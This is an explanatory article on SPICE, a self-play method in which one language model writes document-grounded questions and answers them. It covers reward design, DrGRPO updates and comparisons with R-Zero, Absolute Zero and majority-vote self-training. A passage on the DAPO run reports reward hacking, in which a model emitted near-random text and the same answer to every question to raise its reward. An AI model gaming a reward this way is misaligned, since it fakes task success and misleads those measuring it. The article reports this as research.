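# SPICE: Meta's method for training language models on questions they write from documents

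## What SPICE is and what its authors claim

SPICE (Self-Play In Corpus Environments) is an experimental method for training language models to reason. A single model writes all the questions, basing each one and its answer on a document written by people, and then tries to answer them with the documents hidden. It earns a reward for questions of suitable difficulty and for correct answers. The intention is that getting better at each task helps the model get better at the other.

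Researchers at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, and the National University of Singapore developed SPICE in 2025. Liu and colleagues described the method in *SPICE* (2025), a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) dated October 28. Bo Liu, the first author, was a doctoral student in Singapore, according to Liu's homepage, *Bo Liu (Benjamin Liu)* (2025), and did this work at Meta. Jack Lanchantin and Jason Weston are the last two of the ten authors. Press coverage followed in November. VentureBeat called SPICE a proof of concept in *Meta's SPICE framework lets AI systems teach themselves to reason*, which seems right because the experiments used 20,000 documents and four small models with three to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

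SPICE appears to have remained a preprint. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still cited it as one. That paper describes a successor project, co-led by Liu, in which a model writes whole training environments as computer programs. It is unclear what the team has released for SPICE. Liu's project page, *SPICE* (updated June 2026), has a link labeled "Models" but none for code. Hugging Face, a website where laboratories share open models, listed no model or dataset for the paper as of March 2026. SPADE came with public code, but anyone who wants to repeat the SPICE experiments probably has to rebuild the system from the paper.

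### Where training problems come from

A language model starts out as a base model, a network trained only to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of writing. It holds a great deal of information but uses it erratically. Given a physics question, a base model may continue with a correct derivation or with more physics questions, because either can follow a physics question on a web page.

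Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is one way to make such a model reason more reliably. The model attempts a problem with a known answer several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of working that ended in a correct answer. Nobody has to grade the working, so the method is cheap to run at scale. Liu credits RLVR with the large gains in reasoning from OpenAI's o1 (2024) through DeepSeek-R1 (early 2025).

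The expense comes from preparing the problems. Someone has to collect them, make sure the answers are right, and write a checking program that suits the subject. Checking is easy in arithmetic, where a program can compare two numbers, and in coding, where it can run the code, but much harder for open questions about history or law. Once a model solves a problem on every attempt, it can learn nothing more from it, because no attempt is better than another. The same difficulty affects the more elaborate interactive tasks that developers now use to train AI agents. The SPADE team cites reports that major laboratories were considering budgets of more than $1 billion a year for such tasks, and argues that a fixed pool stops being useful once a model has exhausted it, however large it was.

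Self-play can avoid the need for people to write problems. A model sets tasks for itself or a copy of itself, or competes against a copy, so the supply of practice grows with the model's ability. Programs trained this way passed human level at backgammon and Go.

Those successes depended on rules that settle who won, so a Go program playing itself cannot be mistaken about the result for long. A language model that makes up a history question has no such rules to check the answer against. Liu's earlier work avoided this problem by staying with games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) had language models play zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and used the results as the training signal. The rules still decide who wins, but somebody has to design the games.

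### The two faults

SPICE criticizes ungrounded self-play, in which a model invents both the questions and the answers without consulting an outside source. The paper says this commonly produces a few early gains, followed by a plateau or a decline. Its main example is R-Zero, which trains a question writer and a solver from the same base model. The paper attributes the pattern to two faults.

They call one of them hallucination amplification, the build-up of factual errors when a model trains on its own unchecked questions and answers. Suppose a model falsely believes that Mars has three moons (it has two). It writes the question "How many moons does Mars have?" and records three as the answer. When it attempts the question, it usually answers three, and training rewards those attempts, which strengthens the false belief. Later it writes a harder question, asking how long a probe's tour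 of the Martian moons lasts if it spends four days at each, and records twelve days as the answer. An attempt that correctly counts two moons and answers eight days is marked wrong, and training makes that correct reasoning less likely.

Information symmetry is a separate problem that can arise even if every answer is true. It occurs when the question writer and the solver have exactly the same information. For example, a model may have learned to solve problems about trains and speeds but learned nothing about tides. As question writer, it produces a train problem, and as solver, it applies the same formula it used to write the problem. It then changes the numbers or swaps the trains for boats. It never writes a question about why high tide arrives about fifty minutes later each day, because it hasn't learned that this happens. The model may keep writing questions indefinitely without adding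 any new information.

A question writer can still pose hard questions when it has the same knowledge as the solver. For example, it can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, which it already has but the solver must work to find. Such constructions are common in mathematics and programming but scarce elsewhere, so the complaint about symmetry is strongest for the general, fact-heavy reasoning that SPICE aims to improve, and weaker for the subjects where self-play had done best.

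Liu also argues more broadly that a model observing nothing beyond its own parameters can only pose problems from the range it already covers, and that clever sampling does not widen that range. On this view, a self-improving system has to interact with something outside itself. SPICE is an attempt to work out what that should be for a model that works in text.

### The idea

SPICE trains a language model on questions it writes from a corpus, a large collection of documents. As Challenger, the model reads a passage from the corpus and writes a question, along with a reference answer taken from the passage. As Reasoner, it sees only the question and must answer it from what it already knows. A program compares the two answers, and the Reasoner is rewarded when they match. The Challenger's reward is highest when the Reasoner's pass rate, the share of its sampled answers that match, is close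 to one half, so it gets little reward for questions that are far too easy or far too hard. Both roles share one set of parameters and train together.

The authors call tying questions to documents "corpus grounding", and they expect it to address both faults. The passage gives the reference answer a source other than the model's memory. Because the Reasoner never sees the passage, the Challenger also has information the Reasoner may lack. In one of the project's examples, from early in training, the Challenger used a passage about the scale of the solar system to ask for the diameter of the Moon, with 3,475 km as the correct option among four. If the model had a wrong figure in memory, the text would correct it, which could not happen in the closed loop of the Martian moons example.

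SPICE depends on the Reasoner lacking some information, but hiding the document can also make a question unanswerable. If the answer depends on a fact found only in the passage, the Reasoner can only guess. SPICE therefore instructs the Challenger to write questions that are hard but can be answered without the document. Experiments have to show whether the Challenger succeeds.

Liu acknowledges that SPICE resembles retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents to help answer a user's query, but says the purpose is different. SPICE uses a document to create a problem, then withholds the document from the solver. Liu also concedes that the "interaction" with an environment is limited, since it consists of drawing a document and showing it to the Challenger. The larger ambition was a model that sets its own goals by exploring the world, with the corpus as a manageable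 substitute for the internet. Liu notes that the method doesn't require a fixed corpus and that a Challenger connected to a search engine could write questions about events after its training data ends, though the SPICE experiments did not try this.

### The claims

The case for SPICE comes down to four claims:

1. Corpus grounding removes both hallucination amplification and information symmetry.
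2. The Challenger's questions keep pace with the Reasoner, becoming harder as it improves.
3. The model's reasoning improves across subjects, beyond mathematics and code.
4. The improvement is sustained, where ungrounded self-play levels off or declines.

The project page claims that grounding "fixes" the two faults, while *SPADE*, also with Liu as first author, makes the weaker claim that grounding "mitigates" the limits of ungrounded self-play. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because even when a document is correct, the model can pick the wrong answer from it or write a question that the answer doesn't fit. Some documents are also mistaken. Grounding should therefore make false reference answers rarer, but how much rarer would have to be measured.

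SPICE claims that the questions keep pace with the Reasoner, and the reward does favor harder questions as the Reasoner improves. But the reward depends on how often the Reasoner's answers match the reference answer, and an unclear question can also produce a pass rate of one half. So can a question with a wrong reference answer, if the Reasoner gives that same wrong answer half the time. Evidence for the claim has to show that later questions require more reasoning, not just that an earlier version of the Reasoner fails them more often.

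The claim that SPICE works across many subjects depends on using questions whose answers a simple program can mark. The Challenger writes either multiple-choice questions or questions with a short answer, such as a whole number or a phrase. The SPICE paper reports average gains of roughly nine percentage points on mathematical tests and ten on general reasoning tests. VentureBeat suggested that SPICE could also reduce the need for costly expert-made datasets in law and medicine, but this is a forecast. The training documents came from one collection of mathematical web text and one aimed at general reasoning, and the researchers did not train a specialist model for either profession.

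SPICE is less independent of people than the phrase "self-improvement" suggests. Liu notes that a system that samples documents still builds its tasks out of human experience. SPICE does not need human-written problem sets, but it still depends on human-written text and on the people who chose the corpus, the reward and the instructions to the Challenger.

The boldest claim is that improvement lasts. The preprint's abstract calls the signal from the corpus "near-inexhaustible", and Liu writes that training on 20,000 documents showed no saturation, "so the ceiling is the corpus, not the loop." But a training run that ends while scores are still rising shows only that the method can go at least that far, not what would eventually stop it. The limit could be the corpus, but it could equally be the model's size or the Challenger's skill at writing questions. The SPADE paper places SPICE among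 methods that can collapse when the model's capacity limits the solutions it can reach, or when an imperfect reward encourages degenerate output. It supports that warning with other teams' research on self-training and reports no failed SPICE run, so whether SPICE would collapse remains an open question.

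## How SPICE trains a model, step by step

SPICE trains a model by repeating a cycle 640 times. In each cycle, the model writes questions and answers them, and then its parameters are updated. The example in this section is an invented passage about a tank that holds 1,200 liters, an inlet that fills it in 40 minutes, and a drain that empties it in 60.

### Writing the question

SPICE picks documents at random, each with the same chance, and gives the model a segment of up to 5,992 tokens (words or pieces of words), or around 4,500 words of English. This is short enough to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once.

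As Challenger, the model first decides whether the document suits a multiple-choice or a free-form question. A multiple-choice question has four options, and the instructions recommend it for passages with complex relationships that can support three plausible wrong answers. A free-form question has a short answer of a stated type, which can be an integer, a mathematical expression, or a string of one to three words. The tank passage suits a free-form question with an integer answer. The Challenger reports its choice in JSON, a text format that programs can read.

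The Challenger then writes the question using a second, much longer prompt. *SPICE* prints these prompts in full. Under the multiple-choice prompt, the Challenger must look for information that connects several concepts and avoid single stated facts. It must explain how it will make the question harder, including which shortcuts it will block, and list at least three separate pieces of information that a solver needs. All four options should have about the same length and use the same units, so that their appearance doesn't reveal the answer. The wrong options should come from likely mistakes, such as stopping partway through a calculation.

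The Challenger must then answer its own question. It should reject the question if answering it takes fewer than three steps of reasoning, and make it harder if a student could finish in under thirty seconds. The free-form prompt is similar but adds a check that only one answer is correct. It also contains rules for decimals, lists and true-or-false answers, although the earlier prompt gives the Challenger no way to select those types. Anyone rebuilding the system would have to decide how to handle these rules.

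Both prompts require questions that stand alone. The Challenger may not write "according to the text", and it must include any necessary context in the question. "How long does the tank take to fill with the drain open?" would fail because the Reasoner can't see the document that describes the tank. The question would work if it gave the tank's capacity, the time the inlet takes to fill it, and the time the drain takes to empty it. The Reasoner could then work out that the inlet adds 30 liters a minute and the drain removes 20, so the tank gains 10 liters a minute and fills in 120 minutes.

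This requirement moves facts from the document into the question, which makes the question less a test of memory and more a test of reasoning. But it also removes some of the information asymmetry that SPICE relies on. Once the tank question includes all three numbers, the Challenger has no relevant information that the Reasoner lacks. The document may still be useful as a source of topics and realistic quantities, since a model working from memory might never have written a question about tanks. Leaving out a background fact, such as the density of water, preserves more of the asymmetry but relies on the Reasoner to recall that fact. The prompts don't specify how much to leave out.

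### What counts as a valid question

The Challenger gets up to 1,024 attempts per document to produce at least one valid question. An output is valid if it has the correct format and a program can extract the question and answer from it. The limit is probably this high because small base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, often get the format wrong. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same loop on pages retrieved from the web, but generates only eight candidates per document.

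SPICE then keeps eight of the attempts for training, with the same ratio of valid to invalid. If a quarter of the attempts were valid, it keeps two valid and six invalid ones. The paper does not explain how the numbers are rounded when fewer than one in eight attempts are valid.

The validity check doesn't test whether the reference answer is correct. Suppose the Challenger adds the two flow rates instead of subtracting one from the other. It gets 50 liters a minute and records 24 minutes as the reference answer. The question is clear and the answer is an integer, so the pair passes. The prompts call for supporting quotations and a worked solution, which might expose the mistake, but the paper describes no program or second model that examines them, and the Challenger writes the self-test itself.

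In the paper's formal description, the Challenger extracts the reference answer directly from the document. That would be accurate for a question about the tank's capacity, where the main risk is a copying error. But the prompts steer the Challenger away from such questions, and later in training its questions require derived answers, such as 120, which appears nowhere in the tank passage. Grounding can supply true starting facts, but the model has to derive the answer from them using the same reasoning ability that the training is supposed to improve. The paper doesn't report how often the reference answers are true, which leaves a large gap in the case that corpus grounding removes hallucination amplification.

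The prompts also let the Challenger return an empty question if a document is too simple. The paper doesn't specify how SPICE scores that response. If an empty question counts as invalid, it gets the same penalty as nonsense, and training would encourage the Challenger to produce something from every document.

Some later systems check more than the format. *CasePlay* (2026), which trains models on medical case reports, adds a judge that scores each question's quality against a rubric. In *SCOPE* (2026), a fixed copy of the original model rejects tasks that are unrelated to the source document or that refer to things the solver could not identify. SCOPE found that without these checks, the Challenger drifted into generic tasks unrelated to the document because they earned reward. SPICE has no check that would catch this drift, but SCOPE's result does not show that it happened in SPICE, because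 SCOPE trains on open-ended tasks graded by a model.

### Answering without the document

The model now switches to the role of Reasoner. It receives the question alone, with instructions to reason step by step and put its final answer in a marked box. SPICE samples eight answers to each valid question at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's ordinary randomness in place so the answers can differ. Suppose three answers to the tank question are 120 minutes, two are 24 minutes, and the other three are scattered.

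A program called Math-Verify compares each boxed answer with the reference answer. It treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, but answers that are not mathematical must match exactly, which is probably why the prompts limit string answers to three words. A Reasoner that writes "third law of motion" when the reference answer is "Newton's third law" would still get no credit. Some questions may therefore have a middling pass rate even though the Reasoner is right every time, because its wording varies between attempts.

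Hiding the document also separates SPICE from retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a retrieval system about the tank, a search program finds the passage and places it in the prompt, and the model reads it before answering. The model's parameters stay the same. The system can handle a fact that was not in its training data if the search finds the right page, and its owner can update it by adding documents.

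SPICE uses documents only during training. The finished model has no search program or library for looking up missing facts, so whatever it gained must be in its parameters. It may have learned a better way of working through problems, along with some facts from guesses that earned a reward. A SPICE-trained model can still be used in a retrieval system.

The passage may not be fully hidden from the Reasoner. Only the Challenger has the passage in its prompt, but the two roles share parameters. Because the Challenger's outputs quote the passage, training on them might leave traces of the text in those parameters. The effect is probably small because each document is repeated so few times, though the paper does not test for it.

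### The two rewards

The Reasoner earns 1 for an answer that matches the reference answer and 0 for any other. The Challenger's reward depends on how much the eight results vary. If p is the pass rate, the variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is 0 when all the answers get the same mark and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half are correct. For a valid question, the Challenger earns

reward = exp(−(Var − 0.25)² / 0.02), where Var = p(1 − p).

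An invalid question earns −0.1. With eight answers, a valid question can earn only five different amounts:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Variance | Challenger's reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0.044 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.109 | 0.37 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.188 | 0.82 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.234 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 1 |

The tank question, with three correct answers, earns 0.99. A question with five correct answers earns the same, because the formula reduces the reward equally for questions that are too easy and too hard. As the Reasoner improves, a question that used to produce four correct answers may produce seven, and its reward falls from 1 to 0.37. The Challenger then has to write a harder question to earn the full reward again.

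The paper calls the reward "Gaussian-shaped" because it is a Gaussian (bell-curve) function of the variance, not of the pass rate p. Since p(1 − p) − 0.25 equals −(p − 0.5)², the reward can also be written as exp(−50(p − 0.5)⁴), and the fourth power gives the curve a flat top and steep sides. The Challenger therefore earns nearly the same reward whether a question produces three correct answers or four, but much less if it produces one or none. This tolerance seems sensible with only eight samples, because chance alone often moves the count by one or two. Even a question with a true pass rate of one half would earn about 0.91 on average.

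A multiple-choice question can earn the Challenger a fairly high reward even when it is unanswerable without the document, because random guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. If the guesses spread evenly over the options, such a question earns about 0.68 on average, roughly three quarters of what an ideally difficult question earns, even though answering it involves no reasoning. An equally unanswerable free-form question would usually produce eight wrong answers and earn 0.044. A real model might favor one option, which would lower the multiple-choice reward. Still, the reward does little to discourage unanswerable multiple-choice questions, so SPICE depends heavily on the prompt's requirement that they be answerable without the document.

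The paper describes the two roles as adversarial, but their game is not zero-sum, unlike those in SPIRAL. If the pass rate rises from one eighth to one half, both roles receive more reward. Their interests conflict only above one half, where a higher pass rate increases the Reasoner's reward and reduces the Challenger's.

### Updating the shared parameters

SPICE updates the model based on these rewards using DrGRPO, a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Both methods compare a model's outputs with one another, so they do not need a second network trained to estimate how good each output should have been.

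For the tank question, the average reward of the eight answers is 3/8, or 0.375. DrGRPO subtracts this average from each answer's reward to get its "advantage". Each of the three correct answers has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and each of the five wrong ones has 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct answers, including their working, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones. Each answer's weight in the update is proportional to the size of its advantage. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question doesn't change the Reasoner.

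The average includes the answer being compared with it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that leaving that answer out changes only the scale of the advantages. With eight answers, every advantage would become 8/7 as large, so a correct answer to the tank question would get +0.714.

Now suppose the Challenger had wrongly recorded 24 minutes as the reference answer. Of the same eight answers, the two that added the flow rates would match it, and the Challenger would earn 0.82. Those two answers would each get +0.75, while the three that correctly reached 120 minutes would each get −0.25. The update would teach the model the mistake of adding the rates, even though the reward and the update both worked as designed.

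GRPO has two further steps, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed removing to make DrGRPO. One of them divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That deviation is small when nearly all the answers get the same mark, so dividing by it inflates the influence of questions that are much too easy or much too hard. Measured by the sum of the sizes of its advantages, a question with one correct answer in eight has 44% as much influence as a question with four under DrGRPO, and 66% as much under GRPO. Under DrGRPO, this sum is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the question's pass rate. The Challenger's reward favors the same quantity, and the larger influence is one reason to prefer questions with a pass rate near one half.

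GRPO also divides by the length of the response. A long wrong answer then gets a lighter penalty per token than a short one, so a model can reduce that penalty by writing more. Zichen Liu's team compared the two methods by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Responses kept getting longer with GRPO even after the improvement in reward had slowed. They grew less with DrGRPO, and wrong answers were substantially shorter.

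The Challenger learns in the same way, except that its group consists of the eight attempts kept from one document. Suppose two attempts on the tank passage are valid questions, one answered correctly three times and the other once, and the remaining six are malformed. The rewards are 0.99, 0.37 and six times −0.1, for an average of about 0.095. The first question gets an advantage of +0.89, the second +0.28, and each malformed attempt about −0.2. Training makes even the second question more likely, because its reward is above the group average. Early in training, a Challenger that often fails the format check therefore probably learns mainly to write valid JSON. Once most attempts are valid, it learns mainly from differences in the questions' difficulty.

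The penalty for an invalid question therefore affects training only when the attempts earn different rewards. If all eight attempts are invalid, each earns −0.1 and has an advantage of zero. A valid question that the model never answers correctly earns 0.044, more than the −0.1 for an invalid one, so SPICE can reinforce such questions just for being correctly formatted. WIST avoids this by skipping any document whose valid questions all have zero variance.

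SPICE trains the Reasoner on only one valid question from each document, to keep the amount of training data equal between the two roles. It chooses the question at random, so the answers may well be all correct or all incorrect. If all eight questions sampled for a document are valid, the Reasoner produces 64 answers, 56 of which are used only to calculate the Challenger's rewards. According to the paper, the other eight are also used to train the Reasoner, although the pseudocode lists the Reasoner's sampling step twice.

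SPICE averages rewards separately for the two roles because their typical rewards differ. Suppose the Challenger has mastered the format and averages 0.9, while the Reasoner averages 0.375. A common average would be about 0.64. A question that received 0.82, below the Challenger's average, would then get a positive advantage of 0.18 only because the Reasoner's lower rewards pull the common average down. With separate averages, the same question gets −0.08. DrGRPO separates the roles almost automatically, since each group contains only attempts on one document or answers to one question.

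Evidence that this matters comes from SPIRAL, where Liu and colleagues kept a separate running average for each player in each game. With these averages, the model's score on general reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%. When they subtracted no average at all, the score fell from 44% to 40%, and the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none. This result supports using some suitable baseline more strongly than it supports this particular one. It also comes from games where the two players' rewards were exact opposites, and the SPICE paper does not repeat the experiment.

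Although the two roles share parameters, the algorithm does not directly reward the Reasoner for failing easy questions on purpose. Such failures could make the questions look well pitched and increase the Challenger's reward, but the algorithm applies the Challenger's advantages only to text written as Challenger, and the Reasoner's only to text written as Reasoner. A deliberate failure therefore still counts against the answer that contains it.

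SPICE also drops a common safeguard, a penalty called a KL term for moving too far from the original model. Zichen Liu's team argued that reasoning training can do without it. The penalty is useful when a trained model grades the answers, because that model may become unreliable on unfamiliar outputs, whereas a rule-based checker applies the same rule to any answer. The penalty also requires keeping a copy of the original model in memory. The argument is weaker for SPICE than for training on human-written problems. Math-Verify compares answers by a fixed rule, but the reference answers come from a Challenger that changes throughout training, and they could become less reliable as it moves away from the original model.

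### The scale of the experiments

Half of the 20,000 documents came from Nemotron-CC-Math, the mathematical collection, and half from NaturalReasoning, a project in which a team including three of SPICE's authors had generated 2.8 million reasoning questions from general web text. SPICE used the documents behind those questions but not the questions themselves. The documents needed no labels, but they were a selected part of the web.

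The team trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with four and eight billion parameters, and two OctoThinker models, with three and eight billion. Each experiment ran on eight Nvidia H200 processors for 640 iterations with a batch size of 128. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, stayed at one millionth throughout. Much of the work was generating text. If all eight of the Challenger's attempts were valid for each of 128 documents, the Reasoner would have to write 8,192 answers in a single iteration, in addition to the text the Challenger wrote.

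The paper doesn't make clear exactly how often the model saw each document. The algorithm draws 128 documents per iteration, or 81,920 over the whole run, which averages about four draws per document. The appendix puts the figure at two to three. It also says that each update processes 128 trajectories (complete outputs from either role), but 128 documents with eight outputs per role would produce 2,048. Perhaps the batch size counts something other than documents, or the system splits each iteration into smaller updates. Either way, the model returned to the same documents, so the run tested whether it could keep finding useful questions in familiar text as well as in new text.

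## What went wrong in self-play without outside sources

Bo Liu's team write in *SPICE* that without outside grounding, language models "inevitably plateau or collapse", citing *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They also fault *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which a model trains on programming puzzles, for covering too narrow a subject. A fifth study, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), used problems that people had written, so it is self-training rather than self-play, but it isolates R-Zero's method of deciding which answers are correct.

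| System | Who writes the tasks | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | A copy of the solver's base model | The solver's most common answer |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | A question writer that receives only a topic | The solver's most common answer |
| Language Self-Play | The model, playing against itself | Following instructions has no single correct answer |
| Absolute Zero | The same model that solves them | A Python interpreter |
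| Self-training study | People | The model's most common answer |

"Plateau or collapse" covers three outcomes that need separate evidence. Test scores stop rising in a plateau and fall when accuracy declines. In a loss of variety, the questions or answers become more alike, which can happen for some time before scores change. Anyone with a small set of checked problems can notice a decline and go back to the best version of the model, but stopping early does not fix a plateau.

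### Answers by majority vote

R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model and trains them in turn, one as question writer and the other as solver. A fixed prompt, with no document or example, asks the question writer for a new mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver attempts each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct. The prompt also asks the question writer for a final answer, but R-Zero does not use it as the label.

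Voting helps because a model's correct answers tend to match, while its occasional mistakes tend to differ. Suppose the solver attempts the tank question from the previous section ten times, getting 120 minutes five times and five different wrong answers. The vote picks 120, and training reinforces reasoning that the solver got right only half the time. But if the solver keeps making the same mistake, such as adding the two flow rates, its most common answer will be 24 minutes, and training will reinforce that mistake.

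R-Zero also favors questions on which the vote is uncertain. If p is the share of the ten answers that match the label, the question writer's reward is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The first part is highest when half the answers match and falls to zero when they all do. R-Zero then draws 8,000 questions from the trained question writer and keeps those with three to seven matching answers, so a label can be kept when only three answers in ten support it. Huang and colleagues point out that the lower limit removes many ambiguous questions. But the upper limit removes the questions with the most reliable labels, because agreement among answers generally goes with correctness.

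### R-Zero's rise and decline

Each iteration of R-Zero trains the solver for 15 steps. Huang's team tracked three Qwen3 models over four iterations and averaged their scores on math tests. They also used Google's Gemini to judge how many of the labels were right.

| Solver steps | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Correct labels (4 billion) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 | – |
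| 15 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 30 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 45 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 60 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

The early gains were substantial. After the third iteration, the largest of these models averaged 49.9 in the paper's main results, slightly above the figure in the table. The same base model averaged about 50.6 when trained on problems with human-checked answers. Of the 6.5 points of improvement in the table, 5.5 came in the first iteration.

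All three models' scores then fell. Huang and colleagues call this a collapse, which seems too strong a word. The four-billion-parameter model lost 2.6 points in the last iteration but still finished 3.9 above its starting score, and the two smaller models kept even more of their gains. Huang and colleagues also conclude that larger models improve for longer before declining. That may be right, but the middle model's peak at step 30 was only 0.01 points above its score at step 15, and it regained more than a point between steps 45 and 60. Differences of this size could easily be chance. An eight-billion-parameter model was still improving after three iterations, according to the *R-Zero* project page, which gives no result for a fourth.

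SPICE summarizes this record by saying that R-Zero degrades after three to four iterations, with label accuracy falling from 79% to 63%. Both percentages come from the R-Zero paper, but from a different check than the one in the table. For this check, the researchers took 200 questions from each of the first three iterations and treated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. Accuracy was lower when judged with Gemini, so the true level is uncertain, but it fell steeply by both measures.

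The four-billion-parameter model was still getting better at mathematics while label accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. This was probably because the labels were still more accurate than the model's ordinary answers. On the questions from the third iteration, the solvers got between 45% and 50.5% right on their own, compared with 63% for the vote. Training toward the vote would therefore move the model toward correct answers on average.

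The same check allows a rough test of hallucination amplification. If errors were compounding, later versions of the solver should do worse than earlier ones on the same questions, but they did not. The solvers from steps 15, 30 and 45 scored 59%, 57% and 61% on the first set of questions, and 47%, 45% and 50.5% on the third. Differences of a few points mean little with 200 questions, but nothing suggests that the solver's abilities were eroding. The vote became less reliable mainly because the questions got harder, as the step 15 solver's drop from 59% to 47% shows. This test ends at step 45, so it cannot rule out compounding errors during the decline that followed.

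Huang's team doubts that bad labels were the main cause of the decline. Label accuracy fell by almost the same amount for all three models, from around 70% after one iteration to between 42% and 45% after four, yet the models began to decline at different times. The smallest started to decline when about 70% of its labels had been correct, while the largest kept improving until the figure was below 50%. The team suggests that a loss of diversity, or a growing bias in the model's own output, may matter more. This evidence supports their view but doesn't settle the question, since a small model might tolerate fewer errors. Retraining on the same questions with corrected labels would be a better test. SPICE takes its most specific evidence for hallucination amplification from this team, even though the team favors another explanation.

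Some evidence suggests that variety matters. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for similar questions, the average score fell from 49.1 to 45.8 on mathematical tests and from 31.2 to 28.7 on general reasoning tests. The penalty measures only overlap in wording within a batch, so a question writer can still reword the same few problems or return to them in a later batch. The experiment shows that repetitive questions hurt performance, but not that questions became more repetitive as training went on.

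Another R-Zero experiment, which used a single model for both roles instead of training two separate copies, comes closer to testing information symmetry. The model's math score peaked at 47.3 after the first iteration, then fell with each one, to 43.9 after the fourth. This fits the complaint that a model learns little from questions it writes itself. But the accuracy of its labels also fell faster, from 63% to 34%, so false answers could explain the result equally well. Huang's team suspect overconfidence, because a solver's answers may agree too often when the questions come from its own parameters. SPICE also uses one model for both roles, so its corpus grounding has to make up for an arrangement that made R-Zero worse.

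Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, which Huang and colleagues chose because its objective answers make voting practical. The errors in R-Zero's labels are therefore mostly errors of reasoning, which a document would not necessarily correct. In a follow-up, the team let the question writer choose other subjects, and the eight-billion-parameter model did slightly better on general tests, rising from 31.4% to 32.3% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. That result does not show what happens over many iterations. R-Zero remains almost untested on fact-heavy subjects, where the two faults SPICE describes should do the most damage.

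### The same vote on human-written problems

R-Zero changes its questions and its labels together, so its results don't show which of them causes trouble. Shafayat's team removed the question writer and trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 math model on existing problems with the answers hidden. The model attempted each problem 32 times and earned a reward for each attempt that matched its most common answer. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same problems using the true answers.

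At first the two methods gave similar results. Training on the model's own votes roughly doubled the base model's score on separate competition tests with all three problem sets, and with two of them it did about as well as training on the true answers. The exception was DAPO, a collection of 17,398 mathematics problems, mostly from a website for competition training. On DAPO, the model trained on its own votes peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while the model trained on the true answers kept improving. Performance fell in a similar way on another of the sets when training went through it more than twice.

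In the DAPO run, the reward suddenly jumped as accuracy on the tests declined severely. The model had begun to write strings of nearly random text, followed by the same final answer almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the model raises its reward without doing the intended task. The model was rewarded when its answers agreed with each other, so it could earn the reward by giving the same answer to every question.

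This comparison is the clearest evidence that self-made labels can ruin training. Both runs used the same human-written problems, so information symmetry between question writer and solver cannot be the cause. The result supports the worry behind hallucination amplification, though the mechanism is different. SPICE describes a false belief spreading from an easy question to a harder one, whereas here the model stopped attending to the questions.

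R-Zero has some protection against this failure. If its solver gave the same answer to everything, all ten attempts at each question would match, and the filter would discard every question. R-Zero's much milder decline therefore probably has another cause. SPICE avoids the failure differently. Its Challenger fixes the reference answer before the Reasoner begins, so the Reasoner gains nothing by agreeing with itself. A simpler remedy is to stop training before performance declines. Shafayat and colleagues note that a small set of problems with known answers is enough to find when performance peaks, although those answers are themselves a form of outside information.

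### Answers from a Python interpreter

Absolute Zero gets its answers by running code. One model plays both roles, as in SPICE, and writes short Python programs and inputs for them. The Python interpreter runs each program and records the output. Suppose the model writes a program that sorts a list and returns the second item, with the input [4, 1, 9]. The interpreter returns 4, even if the model predicted a different answer.

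The system turns such material into three kinds of problem. In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and must predict the output. In abduction, it sees the program and the output and must find an input that would produce it. The system checks the answer by running the program, so for the sorting program with output 4, it accepts either [4, 1, 9] or [2, 4, 7]. In induction, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs, along with a short description, and must write a program that also works on further examples.

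This design makes Absolute Zero a useful test case for the two faults that SPICE attributes to self-play without outside sources. Hallucination amplification should not arise, at least in the answers, because the model's mistakes cannot carry over to the interpreter. Information symmetry remains almost complete, since the question writer and the solver have the same knowledge and no documents. Only the result of running the program is new to both of them.

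Absolute Zero's two roles have the same knowledge, but only its smallest model appeared to stop improving. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the model with three billion parameters seemed to level off, while those with seven and 14 billion continued to improve beyond 200 steps. Average scores across separate programming and mathematics tests rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for the three sizes, and Zhao and colleagues reported no decline in accuracy. These results suggest that a trustworthy source of answers matters more than a difference in knowledge between the two roles, at least in programming and for runs of this length.

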